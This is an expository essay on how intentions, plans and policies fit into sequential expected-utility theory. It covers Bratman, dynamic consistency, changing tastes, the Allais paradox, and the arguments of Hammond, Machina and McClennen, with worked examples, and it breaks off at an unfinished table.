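# Representing intentions and plans within sequential expected-utility decision theory

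## What are an intention, a plan and a policy?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options, given its beliefs and preferences. In its standard form, expected-utility theory, the agent weights the value of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities and chooses the option with the highest total. Sequential decision theory extends this to a series of choices over time, where earlier choices limit later ones and the agent may learn something between choices. Both describe an agent by its beliefs, its preferences and the rules of action that follow from them. Neither separately represents an intention, the state of having settled on an action before the time to act.

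Much of ordinary life depends on such states. A person who decides on Monday to fly home on Sunday books a ticket, turns down invitations for Sunday evening and tells her family when to expect her. She does not reconsider each morning whether to go. Philosophers disagree about whether such a state is anything more than a combination of beliefs and desires, and about whether having adopted a plan can make it rational to carry it out. One precise form of the first question is whether an intention amounts to a preference over policies, where a policy is a complete rule for action. Designers who build an AI system around a reward or utility function face a practical version of this question, because they need to know how much of a person's plan such a function can represent.

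### Intentions and plans

Much of the modern discussion starts from the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman. His *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans of action. Bratman begins with intentions for the future and characterises them by their role in a person's thinking and conduct. An older approach begins with the action and explains it by a desire and a belief. For example, a man raises his arm because he wants a cab and believes that raising his arm will bring one.

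In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman uses his own travel as an example. He intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he needs to work out how to get to the airport. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he rules it out because he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon. He could still take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them in the usual way, by weighing speed and convenience against cost. If he decides to take a cab at six, he will normally at least try to take one when he sees that it is six.

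An intention controls what a person does when the time comes, whereas a desire only inclines him one way. An intention also prompts him to reason about means and rules out options that conflict with what he has already settled. Two requirements underlie these roles. The consistency requirement is that a person must be able to carry out all of his plans together in a world where his beliefs are true. Means-end coherence requires him to fill in his plans in time, with steps at least as detailed as he believes they now need to be. A traveller violates means-end coherence if he still intends to catch the Sunday flight and believes that he must arrange transport now, but doesn't arrange any.

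A plan, in this sense, is a usually incomplete set of intentions for the future. The logician Olivier Roy gives the example of a doctorate. The general intention to obtain one comes first, and narrower intentions about a topic and a supervisor fall under it. Bratman gives two reasons for having such plans. People often lack time to deliberate at the moment of action, and settling matters early lets them coordinate with others and with their own later activities. For example, a traveler's wife can arrange to meet his plane only if she can rely on him to be on it.

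Intentions could serve neither purpose if people reconsidered them at the first new fact, so they also resist reconsideration. How much they should resist it is harder to settle. Bratman imagines someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than she expected, though she can afford them. If she had learned that she could not get in, she would have had to reconsider, since people cannot rationally intend what they believe is impossible. If she had learned of a further attraction in the play, she would have had no reason to reconsider. The higher price gives her some reason to reconsider but does not oblige her to.

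Whether she should reconsider depends partly on how much time it would take and how much it would disrupt her other arrangements. Suppose a fresh comparison would now favour the concert, but not by enough to justify that time and disruption. Then it is reasonable for her to go into the theatre, even though it would have been reasonable to choose the concert if she had been deciding from scratch. Donald Davidson, the philosopher most closely associated with the desire-and-belief approach, likened an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable given present knowledge. Bratman replies that this analogy hides the kind of stability her intention has.

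People seldom work out whether to reconsider a plan. They rely on habit, and Bratman judges the habit by its expected long-run effect on how far they satisfy their rational desires. But he holds that a person with no special reason to distrust her judgement must reconsider when dropping the plan would obviously be better, even after counting the drawbacks of rethinking. The philosopher Edward McClennen disagrees and defends keeping to certain plans even then.

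### How an intention differs from a desire

Roy (2005) observes in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?* that contradictory desires are common but contradictory intentions are irrational. For example, a person can reasonably want to spend Sunday evening with a friend in the city and also want to be home that evening, but she can't reasonably *intend* both if she knows that she cannot do both.

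Making a desire stronger does not turn it into an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports Bratman's argument that even a person's predominant desire need not commit her to act. A person can also commit to an option without desiring it more than the alternative. In the story of Buridan's ass, the animal starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer one. A person in that position simply picks one, and can then plan around her choice even though she likes it no better than the other. A utility function that gives both bales the same number does not show which one she has settled on.

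On Bratman's view, prior intentions set the framework within which a person weighs her reasons, largely by fixing which options she considers. He rejects the view that a decision just adds weight to the chosen option. That would make the decision one consideration among many, whereas the demand to find means for one's ends is strict. It would also mean that a foolish decision could create the reason that tips the balance towards carrying it out.

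Against this account, Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the view that intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs. Other critics doubt the consistency requirement, because a person may sensibly pursue two goals in the hope of reaching either, while knowing that she can reach only one. Bratman answers that she intends only to *try* for each, and Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies intention-like states. These disputes concern what an intention is made of and how strict its norms are, and either way the functions that Bratman describes still need to be accounted for. Someone who reduces intentions to desires and beliefs, for example, has to say which desires and beliefs perform those functions.

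### Utility, decision trees and policies

In decision theory, to prefer one option to another is to judge it more desirable. If an agent can compare every pair in a finite set of options, and its comparisons never form a cycle, we can assign each option a number, called its utility, so that preferred options get higher numbers. These utilities represent only the order of the options. To measure how far apart the options are in desirability, theorists use gambles.

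The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has an example with three holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. Bangkok then has a utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. In general, an option that leads to outcomes O₁, …, Oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ has the expected utility

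EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ).

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences over lotteries meet a few conditions, one can describe the agent as maximising a sum of this form. The utilities summarise the agent's preferences and are not a separate motive behind them.

A decision tree lays out choices and chance events in the order in which they occur. *Thinking before Acting* (Roy 2008) gives a small example. The agent first chooses between going down, which yields 40, and flipping a coin. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets nothing. If it lands tails, the agent chooses again, between going up, which yields nothing, and going down, which yields 100.

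One solves the tree by working out the last choice first, which game theorists call backward induction. After tails the agent would go down, since 100 exceeds 0, so reaching that point is worth 100. The coin flip is therefore worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50. This is more than the 40 available immediately, so the agent should flip.

The same tree separates a policy from a plan. A policy (Roy's word is "strategy") gives an action for every choice point, including points that the policy itself prevents the agent from reaching. There are four of them here:

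| First choice | Choice after tails | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Go down | Go up | 40 |
| Go down | Go down | 40 |
| Flip the coin | Go up | 0 |
| Flip the coin | Go down | 50 |

The policies in the top two rows differ only in what the agent would do after a coin flip that never takes place. Roy uses "plan of action" for a rule that leaves out such instructions, so "go down at once" is a single complete plan of action that fits both rows. He also allows partial plans, which leave open some choices that may arise. Everyday plans resemble partial plans because they usually leave much for the agent to decide later, whereas a policy covers even situations that cannot arise if the agent follows it.

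Backward induction works the same way when somebody else makes the later choice. In another of Roy's examples, a woman chooses between a football match and a concert, and her partner sees her choice before making his own. Both would rather go together than apart, and both like football better. She reasons that he will follow her wherever she goes, so she chooses football. She treats his choice as something to predict, and an agent can treat its own later choices the same way.

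### Ulysses and the sirens

The standard illustration comes from Homer. Ulysses must sail past an island whose sirens sing so sweetly that sailors who hear them never leave. If he has his crew tie him to the mast, he will hear the song and get home to Ithaca, but with some humiliation. If he sails unrestrained, he will later have to choose between staying on the island and sailing on. Before setting out, he prefers hearing the song as a free man and going home to going home tied to the mast, and he prefers either to staying on the island. But he knows that hearing the song will change his preferences and make him want to stay.

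Decision theorists distinguish three ways of dealing with such a tree.

| Approach | How the agent treats the later choice | What Ulysses does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive choice | Assumes that every path through the tree is open, and starts on the one that looks best now | Sails unrestrained, meaning to sail on | Stays on the island |
| Sophisticated choice | Predicts the later choice, and picks the best plan among those it will in fact follow | Has himself tied to the mast | Reaches home, humiliated |
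| Resolute choice | Adopts the plan it judges best, and later carries it out because it adopted it | Sails unrestrained and keeps to his course | Reaches home as a free man |

Suppose Ulysses assigns a utility of 10 to sailing on unrestrained, 6 to being tied to the mast, and 0 to failing to sail on. If p is the probability that he would sail on when unrestrained, then remaining unrestrained has an expected utility of 10p, which is better than the mast only if p is above 0.6. The sophisticated Ulysses sets p at 0 and chooses the mast. The naive Ulysses remains unrestrained because he treats his later choice as already made, which amounts to acting as if p were 1.

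The table's row for resolute choice shows what resolution would achieve if Ulysses were capable of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that resolute and sophisticated choice differ only under conditions that Ulysses does not meet, because the song changes his attitudes. Defenders of resolute choice usually invoke it for agents whose preferences over gambles violate one of the axioms of expected-utility theory.

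Many decision theorists also find it obscure how an agent could act against its preferences to honour a plan, since doing so seems to show that it did not have those preferences. They argue that if the agent values keeping to its plans, that value belongs in the description of the outcomes. This gives one proposal for representing an intention, which is to treat "went home, as planned" and "went home" as different outcomes with different utilities.

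Cases like that of Ulysses also arise in everyday life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a person who wants to save for retirement but, whenever the time comes to save, prefers one more small indulgence. A naive saver keeps making and breaking the same plan, while a sophisticated one might arrange for the bank to take the money before she can spend it.

### Three tests for a representation

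To claim that a policy or a utility function *represents* an intention can mean several things. Three tests separate them.

The weakest test is the expected-course test, which a representation passes if it yields the same acts as the intention when everything goes as the agent expects. A policy of taking a cab at six passes this test for Bratman's Sunday journey. But different intentions can lead to the same act. Bratman's best-known example involves two wartime pilots. Terror Bomber intends to kill the children in an enemy school to terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber intends to destroy a munitions plant, and knows that the blast will also kill the children in the school next to it. In a tree with only two branches, "bomb" and "do not bomb", both pilots choose to bomb, so their policies are identical.

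The change test is whether the acts still agree when circumstances or information differ from what the agent expected. Roy applies it to the two pilots by adding a chance event at the start of the tree, which determines whether the children are in the school. Terror Bomber's policy is then to bomb only if they are there, and Strategic Bomber's is to bomb in either case. Policies do fairly well on this test because they cover unexpected situations, though only those included in the tree. A utility function that the agent maximises afresh at each step does less well. In the theatre example, a woman maximising such a function would go to the concert as soon as the higher ticket price made it the better option, unless the function also counted the effort of reconsidering.

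The deliberation test is the most demanding, because the representation must play the same part in the agent's thinking as the intention it represents. A ranking of policies can place every policy that includes the afternoon limousine below every policy that does not. The traveller then takes the cab, as before, but only after comparing the limousine with the other options. In Bratman's account he never considers the limousine, because his appointment has already ruled it out. A finished policy also leaves him no means to work out.

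Roy argues that policies and plans are functionally equivalent for an ideal agent, one that can reason without limit or effort. Such an agent has no use for an incomplete plan, because it can fill in every detail at the start. It doesn't need to reconsider either, because it has allowed in advance for everything it might learn. Its policy is also automatically consistent, since a policy assigns exactly one action to each choice point. Roy argues that plans and policies are not equivalent for agents with limited powers of reasoning, because these agents' plans help determine which options they compare.

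A representation can therefore pass one test and fail another. Suppose we write out the theatre-goer's full policy, including instructions to go in at any ticket price she can afford and to ignore any rival concert she hears of on the way. The policy matches her acts on the expected evening and on every other evening it covers, but it leaves out that she came to act this way by not reopening a question she had settled.

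## When does the best plan stay best as it is carried out?

The theatre-goer who reconsiders at the door may reach a different answer from the one she reached at home. Decision theorists call an agent dynamically consistent if the plan it first judged best still comes out best whenever it recalculates, so that it follows that plan at each later choice. Such an agent can carry out its plan without any commitment to it, because a fresh calculation would lead to the same acts. So if an agent calculates without effort, an intention could change what it does only where dynamic consistency fails.

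### An investor and a test

A venture will either return 10 or lose 10, and an investor puts the probability of success at 0.6. Before deciding whether to invest, she can pay 1 for a test that reveals the outcome. All amounts are utilities. She has six plans to compare.

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Invest without testing | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 |
| Test, then invest only on good news | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5 |
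| Test, then invest whatever the news | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Test, then stay out whatever the news | −1 |
| Test, then invest only on bad news | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−10) − 1 = −5 |

Backward induction picks the same plan. If she takes the test, investing leaves her with 9 after good news (the return of 10 less the price of the test) and −11 after bad news, while staying out leaves her with −1 either way. She would therefore invest only after good news, so testing has an expected value of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × (−1) = 5, compared with 2 for investing without the test.

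The agreement follows from the form of expected utility. Write V(good) for the utility she can expect from what she does after good news, and V(bad) for the utility she can expect from what she does after bad news. Any plan that starts with the test then has the value

EU = 0.6 × V(good) + 0.4 × V(bad).

What she does after one test result does not affect the value of the other, so she gets the largest sum by maximizing V(good) and V(bad) separately. Before the test, she ranked her options after good news by 0.6 × V(good). Once the good news has arrived, she ranks them by V(good) alone, and dropping the factor of 0.6 does not change the ranking. The same reasoning applies to each stage of a longer tree.

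An observer cannot check directly whether someone is dynamically consistent, because the original plan exists only in her mind. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, addresses this with a second tree that has the same chance events in the same order, but where the agent must fix all her choices before any of those events occurs. The investor might, for example, leave binding instructions with a broker before the test. She is dynamically consistent if those instructions match the choices she makes in person as they arise.

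Staying out after bad news does not violate the requirement, even if she had hoped to invest, because her plan already provided for that news. Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that the requirement concerns departures from a plan that result from neither new information nor a slip.

The investor's plan stays best because her case meets four conditions. The simplest is that her utilities stay the same throughout. Another is that she updates by Bayes' rule, so that her probability of success after the test equals the probability she previously gave it conditional on that result. If she ignored the bad news and still put success at 0.6, investing would seem to her to be worth 2 more than staying out, so she would invest. She would then be carrying out "invest whatever the news", which was worth 1, when a plan worth 5 was available. Brian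 Skyrms proved a general result of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. If an agent maximises expected utility and foresees her own later choices, but plans to learn in a way that conflicts with Bayes' rule, then in certain specially built trees she will choose a course that is sure to turn out worse than another she could have had.

The chances must also not depend on which plan she chooses. If the seller could tell which clients invest only on good news, and kept good ventures away from them, the figure of 0.6 would not apply to her best plan. Predictors and partners who respond to a person's plan break this condition, and they raise other problems too. Finally, she must settle ties the same way each time. If bad news meant only that the venture would break even, investing and staying out would tie, and she might plan one and do the other. She would lose nothing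 by her own standards, but a colleague who had relied on her plan might lose something.

### Why an ideal agent's plans are policies

These conditions also explain how far one can take Roy's (2005) claim that an ideal agent's plans are simply policies. For each function that Bratman assigns to plans, Roy asks whether a policy performs it or an ideal agent can do without it.

Plans arrange narrower intentions under broader ones. Roy argues that an ideal agent doesn't need this order to show which aims matter most, because its utilities already sum up everything it cares about in each outcome. An ideal agent also never forgets a fact or miscalculates, so it never adopts a plan that its own beliefs make impossible, which people must take care to avoid.

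Stability is the hardest function to deal with. Roy's ideal agent never needs to reconsider, because it could have made any later calculation at the start. This is enough only if the later calculation would give the same answer, which Roy ensures by defining ideal agents as flawless utility maximisers who do not suffer from weakness of will. Given this definition and the four conditions that hold for the investor, the agent behaves the same way whether it follows its policy or calculates afresh at every step. Decision theorists could therefore leave intentions out of the theory and still get all of this agent's acts right.

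The argument does not cover an agent whose values change between Monday and Tuesday, even if its powers of calculation are unlimited. Such an agent can foresee everything and still find that it will not follow its best plan.

### When tastes change

In the classic treatment of this problem, *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) considered a consumer who chooses the spending plan that looks best to him today. As Lotito recounts, the consumer may later abandon the plan even though everything he expected about his desires and his means has come true.

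Suppose a person values a sum of money at its amount divided by (1 + the delay in days). On day 10 she will choose between receiving 60 that day and 100 on day 12.

| Seen from | 60 on day 10 | 100 on day 12 | Which she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 60/11 ≈ 5.5 | 100/13 ≈ 7.7 | 100 |
| Day 8 | 60/3 = 20 | 100/5 = 20 | Neither |
| Day 10 | 60/1 = 60 | 100/3 ≈ 33.3 | 60 |

On day 0 she plans to wait for the 100, but on day 10 she takes the 60, although she has learned nothing new. She switches because the two extra days add little to an already long delay when she considers them on day 0, but are the whole delay by day 10.

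Exponential discounting, which multiplies a sum by the same factor for each day of delay, never produces this reversal. With a factor of 0.9, the two sums are worth about 20.9 and 28.2 on day 0, and 60 and 81 on day 10. The later sum is worth 1.35 times as much as the earlier one on every date from day 0 to day 10, because the comparison depends only on the two-day gap. A less patient person, with a factor of 0.7, would choose the 60 on day 10, but on day 0 she would already have planned to do so. Impatience alone therefore does not cause the reversal. If the weight on a sum depends only on its delay, exponential weights are the only ones that rule out reversals for every pair of sums and dates.

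Someone who foresees the reversal has a reason to commit herself in advance. On day 0, the prospect of taking 60 on day 10 is worth 60/11 to her, while a guaranteed 71 on day 12 is worth 71/13, which is slightly more. She would therefore give up 29 of the 100 to avoid having the choice on day 10.

The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1976 that the passage of time is not essential to the problem, using the example of a person considering an addictive drug. Her first choice is to take it for a while and then stop, her second is to abstain, and her last is to become an addict. But once she has started, she will prefer to continue. She becomes an addict if she is naive and abstains if she is sophisticated.

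Writers disagree about whether the abstainer is dynamically consistent. Lotito says she is, because she does what she planned to do. Etchart-Vincent says she is not, because the plan the abstainer keeps is not the one she ranks highest, and she is also inconsistent under the definition used here. The abstainer acts on an intention, but she has given up the plan she would have adopted had she trusted herself to follow it.

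A commitment device can serve either plan. In Etchart-Vincent's version, where the drug is alcohol, one drinker throws away her bottles so that she can abstain as she has decided to. Another wants to drink a little and then stop, so she arranges for help with stopping. Only the second drinker is pursuing her favourite plan. Each device adds an option that the original tree lacked, so neither shows that either drinker could have kept to her plan in that tree.

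A plan can stay best even when the person's tastes change. In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, the economists Selden and Wei (2015) give the exact condition for a person who spreads her spending over three periods. Whatever she spent in the first period, her later ranking of the ways to divide the rest must match her earlier ranking. The strength of her preferences can change without affecting the plan.

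Selden and Wei also point out cases in which tastes do change but naive and sophisticated people behave alike. Robert Pollak found one in 1968, in which the utility of spending an amount is its logarithm. Suppose a naive person has 110 to spend, and in each period she weights the present by 1, the next period by 1/2 and the one after by 1/3. With logarithmic utility she divides her money in proportion to the weights, so she plans to spend 60, then 30, then 20. When the second period arrives she has 50 left, and her weights for the last two periods are now 1 and 1/2, so she spends 33.3 and leaves 16.7. A sophisticated person foresees that she will divide the remainder two to one, but her best first step is still to spend 60, so she also spends 60, 33.3 and 16.7.

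A third person with unchanging weights of 1, 5/9 and 5/18 would plan exactly this spending at the start and carry it out. The three spending records are identical, although one person broke her plan, another settled for second best and the third kept to the plan she wanted. So we can't always tell from a record of someone's acts whether she had a plan and kept it.

### When the agent breaks the independence axiom

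A plan can fail even when tastes stay fixed. The best-known case starts from two pairs of gambles devised by the French economist Maurice Allais.

| Gamble | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1B | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 2A | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 2B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

The most common pattern among experimental subjects is to prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. Write u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of five million, one million and nothing. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers 1A to 1B must have

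u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0). Adding 0.89u(0) to both sides gives 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0) > 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0), so she must prefer 2A to 2B.

The pattern violates the independence axiom, one of the conditions behind the expected-utility formula. According to the axiom, mixing the same third gamble into two options with the same probability should not change which one an agent prefers. For any gambles A, B and Q and any positive probability p, the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers getting A with probability p and Q otherwise to getting B with probability p and Q otherwise.

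Lotito describes how the decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned the Allais gambles into a sequence of events. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. At nine o'clock the agent draws a ball. If it is orange, she receives a prize Q. If it is white, she chooses at five past nine between A, a sure $1 million, and B, a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. At five to nine she must announce which she would choose.

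If Q is $1 million, planning to choose A amounts to 1A and planning to choose B amounts to 1B. If Q is nothing, they amount to 2A and 2B. The two trees differ only in what happens if an orange ball is drawn, which has a probability of 89% in each. An agent with the common pattern of preferences announces A when Q is $1 million and B when Q is nothing.

Now suppose she draws a white ball. She can no longer win the orange prize, so the two trees are identical from here on. If she considers only what can still happen, she must choose the same option in both trees, and so she will act against her plan in one of them. Choosing A breaks the plan she announced when Q was nothing, and choosing B breaks the plan she announced when Q was $1 million.

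Raiffa asked such an agent whether her choice between A and B would depend on what Q was, and whether her announcement at five to nine would differ from her choice at five past. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, splits the independence axiom into two parts that match these questions. Replacement separability requires her ranking of A and B within a larger gamble to stay the same whatever the rest of the gamble is. Mixture separability requires that ranking to match the one she would give in a direct choice between A and B. Someone with the common Allais preferences violates replacement separability, so in one of the trees she also violates mixture separability.

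Suppose she prefers A in a direct choice, and consider the tree in which Q is nothing. If she is naive, she announces B and then takes A. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and plans A from the start. Her behaviour in the tree is then consistent with maximising expected utility, although she still prefers 2B to 2A when she must choose between them once and for all.

If she had to make a binding choice before seeing the colour of the ball, she would choose B and get 2B. If she sees the ball first, she will choose A and get 2A, which she likes less. Because she foresees this, she would pay something to avoid seeing the ball before she chooses. The investor, by contrast, would pay up to 4 for the test result, because her best plan would be worth 6 with a free test and 2 without it.

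The Allais pattern is weaker evidence about plans than it first appears, because it comes from choices between gambles that people make in a single step. Many people prefer 1A and 2B, but this does not show what they would do after drawing a white ball. Etchart-Vincent noted in 2002 that experiments on sequential choice were still scarce and hard to interpret.

### Hammond's argument for expected utility

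Hammond used this kind of conflict to argue that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, starts from the agent's behaviour in decision trees and works out what preferences that behaviour reveals. His argument needs four assumptions:

- The agent has some way of behaving in every finite decision tree that one can build from the possible consequences, where every chance branch has a positive probability. It cannot avoid the awkward trees.
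- At any choice point, the agent behaves as it would in a tree that began there. This is separability.
- The results of its behaviour depend only on which consequences are available, and not on how the tree arranges the choices that lead to them. Hammond calls this consequentialism.
- Its behaviour is continuous, so that tiny changes in probabilities do not make its choices jump.

The first three assumptions imply that the agent's choices reveal a consistent ranking that satisfies the independence axiom. If we add continuity, the agent must maximise expected utility. Further assumptions also yield subjective probabilities and Bayes' rule.

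Independence follows from comparing two decision trees. In the first, the agent receives Q with probability 1 − p and otherwise chooses between A and B. By separability, it chooses A at that point exactly when it would choose A over B on their own. In the second, the agent chooses once, at the outset, between "A with probability p, otherwise Q" and "B with probability p, otherwise Q". Both trees offer the same consequences, so by the third assumption the result must be the same. The agent therefore chooses A over B exactly when it chooses the gamble containing A over the gamble containing B, which is the independence axiom.

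A similar comparison shows why the agent needs a consistent ranking. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If she is offered A now or a later choice between B and C, she takes A, because she foresees that she would choose B later. If she is instead offered B now or a later choice between A and C, she takes B, because she foresees that she would choose C later. The same three options are available in both cases, but she ends up with a different one because the order of the choices has changed.

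The word "consequentialism" causes some confusion here. Machina and Etchart-Vincent use it to mean separability, the requirement to ignore the rest of the tree. In these terms, Etchart-Vincent restates Hammond's result as an equivalence. It applies to an agent that can rank all gambles consistently, has continuous preferences, respects separability, and treats a gamble over gambles as equal to the single gamble with the same overall probabilities. Such an agent is dynamically consistent in every tree if and only if its preferences satisfy independence.

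Someone who finds separability obvious will conclude from this form of the theorem that the Allais preferences are irrational, but someone who finds those preferences reasonable can reject separability instead. Hammond therefore needs a further reason to think that a rational agent should ignore branches it can no longer reach. His opponents also dispute his understanding of consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by Teddy Seidenfeld, who proposed a subtler test based on later points where the agent is indifferent between its best options. Agents who merely lack a complete ranking do better on this test than agents who have one but violate independence, whereas Hammond's standard does not distinguish between them.

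### Machina's mother and her coin

Machina argues directly against separability. Once the agent has drawn a white ball, she no longer risks drawing an orange one, but Machina holds that the risk she bore has been "consumed" and is not "irrelevant". He argues that her choice between gambles may reasonably depend on risks she has already borne, just as her choice of dinner may depend on what she ate for lunch.

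To put this to work, let V be the function by which she ranked whole gambles at the start. At five past nine, a separable agent compares V(A) with V(B). Machina's agent keeps the prize on the orange branch in the calculation and compares

V(Q with probability 0.89, A with probability 0.11)

with

V(Q with probability 0.89, B with probability 0.11).

These are the same two gambles she compared at five to nine, so she ranks them the same way and carries out her plan. If Q was $1 million she takes A, and if Q was nothing she takes B.

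Machina supports the idea with a story about a mother who has one treat and two children, a daughter and a son. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child directly. Nobody who maximises expected utility over who gets the treat can have these preferences. If the outcome has utility u whichever child gets the treat, the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5u + 0.5u = u, which is no better than giving the treat to either child directly.

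In Machina's example, the mother tosses the coin and her daughter wins. Her son points out that she prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, and he asks her to toss again. If she considered only what could still happen, she would have to agree. She would also have to agree after every later toss, so neither child would ever get the treat. She refuses because her son has already had his chance.

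The mother seems sensible, and her plan works only if the first toss still matters after the coin has landed. Her case is therefore a strong reply to anyone who treats separability as self-evident. It helps the Allais chooser less. The first toss matters to the mother because it gave her son a fair chance, and she cares about fairness. It is harder to say why, once a white ball has been drawn, the prize for drawing an orange one should make a sure million less attractive than a gamble.

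Defenders of expected utility can also accommodate the mother's preferences by describing the outcomes more fully. "The daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" and "the daughter gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes, and the mother prefers the first. Once she has tossed the coin, giving the treat to the winner produces the outcome she prefers, and she gains nothing by tossing again. Under this description, her preferences satisfy independence and she has no reason to depart from her plan.

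The Allais gambles can be treated the same way. The Stanford entry describes a proposal by Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson on which winning nothing is worse for someone who could have had a guaranteed prize. This explains why people avoid 1B, where a sure million was on offer, but accept 2B, where it was not. In Raiffa's urn, though, the agent is always offered a sure million if the ball is white, whatever Q was. Someone who dreads turning down a sure million may therefore plan to take A in both trees. She would keep her plan, but she would no longer treat "choose B if the ball is white" as the same option as 2B, although both give the same chances of the same sums.

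### What each side gives up

Anyone who accepts Hammond's argument must either hold that many thoughtful people are irrational when they choose 1A and 2B, or redescribe what they are choosing between. Redescription makes the theory easier to defend but less informative. If any fact about the past can be part of an outcome, almost any pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function, and Hammond's argument no longer rules out the Allais preferences. He therefore needs to limit which differences count as differences in outcome.

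People who reject independence have three options. One is to be sophisticated, which means keeping separability and giving up the plan they think best whenever they foresee that they would not follow it. Etchart-Vincent rates this approach fairly well as a description of how people choose and as something they can compute. Its drawback is that a sophisticated agent may pay to avoid free information. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends such payments by distinguishing the aim of acting well from that of having accurate beliefs. On her view, a person can have good practical reason to decline evidence that would improve her beliefs.

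An agent can also stop treating a gamble over gambles as equal to the corresponding single gamble, as the economist Uzi Segal has proposed. She can then keep both separability and dynamic consistency, but she can no longer multiply probabilities along the branches of a tree, which makes long trees difficult to evaluate. Etchart-Vincent adds that people often don't treat the two kinds of gamble as equal, so the proposal has some support as a description of how people choose.

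Machina's agent keeps her preferences and her best plan, but she has to remember the risks she faced earlier, including prizes on branches that never came about. Two people with the same tastes and the same options ahead of them may be right to choose differently because their past risks differed. Lotito regards Machina's approach as substantially equivalent to McClennen's resolute choice, since both lead the agent to carry out her original plan. But Machina's agent does so because she prefers B when she reaches the choice, given the risks she has faced, so she needs no intention to hold her to it. McClennen's agent chooses B because she decided on it earlier, and McClennen has to explain how that decision can give her a reason to act on it.

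## Can having adopted a plan make it rational to carry it out?

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) argues that a person can have good reason to carry out a plan because she adopted it, even when she would choose differently if she were deciding afresh. To reach this conclusion, he breaks Hammond's argument for expected utility into smaller assumptions, asks which of them someone with Allais-type preferences should give up, and settles on separability.

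### Four conditions on choice over time

As Lotito explains, McClennen's conditions concern which plans an agent finds acceptable. Roughly, a plan is acceptable to her if she ranks no other available plan above it.

- Simple reduction applies where she makes one choice at the outset and chance does the rest. She then ranks her plans exactly as she ranks the gambles they amount to.
- Normal-form coincidence means that she accepts the same plans whether she must carry them out step by step or can start them with a single choice, for example by programming a machine to make every later move.
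- Dynamic consistency means that when she reaches a later choice, she accepts exactly those options that continue a plan she accepted at the start.
- Separability is the same requirement as in Hammond's argument, that she choose as she would if the tree began there.

Together the four conditions yield the independence axiom. Suppose an agent has a probability p of getting to choose between A and B, and otherwise receives Q, and that she prefers "A with probability p, otherwise Q" to "B with probability p, otherwise Q". Simple reduction implies that she would pick the plan of taking A if she had to settle everything at the outset. Normal-form coincidence implies that she also picks that plan when she will have to carry it out herself. Dynamic consistency implies that she then accepts A and rejects B when the choice arrives. Separability implies that she would do the same if someone simply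 offered her A or B, so she prefers A to B, by simple reduction again. Every step also works in reverse, which gives the axiom.

McClennen also derives the ordering axiom, which requires an agent's choices to fit a single ranking. Verbeek (2007), in *Justifying Rational Choice*, illustrates part of the derivation with a small decision tree. The agent can take B now or go on to a choice between A and C. Suppose she would pick A if she could choose among all three directly. Normal-form coincidence then requires her to plan to reach A, dynamic consistency requires her to take A at the later choice, and separability requires her to take A from a menu of only A and C. Removing B from the menu therefore cannot change her choice from A to C.

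### What each kind of chooser gives up

Anyone who violates independence must break at least one of the four conditions. McClennen shows how, using the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's pair of choices. An agent prefers a sure $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500. She also prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with each chance multiplied by 0.34, so under independence she should rank the options the same way in both.

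McClennen puts these gambles into a tree. If the agent goes up at the start, she has a 34% chance of reaching a choice between the sure $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500, and a 66% chance of getting nothing. If she goes down, she has a 34% chance of $2,401 and a 66% chance of $1. Going down is better than a 34% chance of $2,400, because it pays a dollar more whatever happens. But she prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to going down.

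| Chooser | What she does | What this amounts to at the start | Condition she breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
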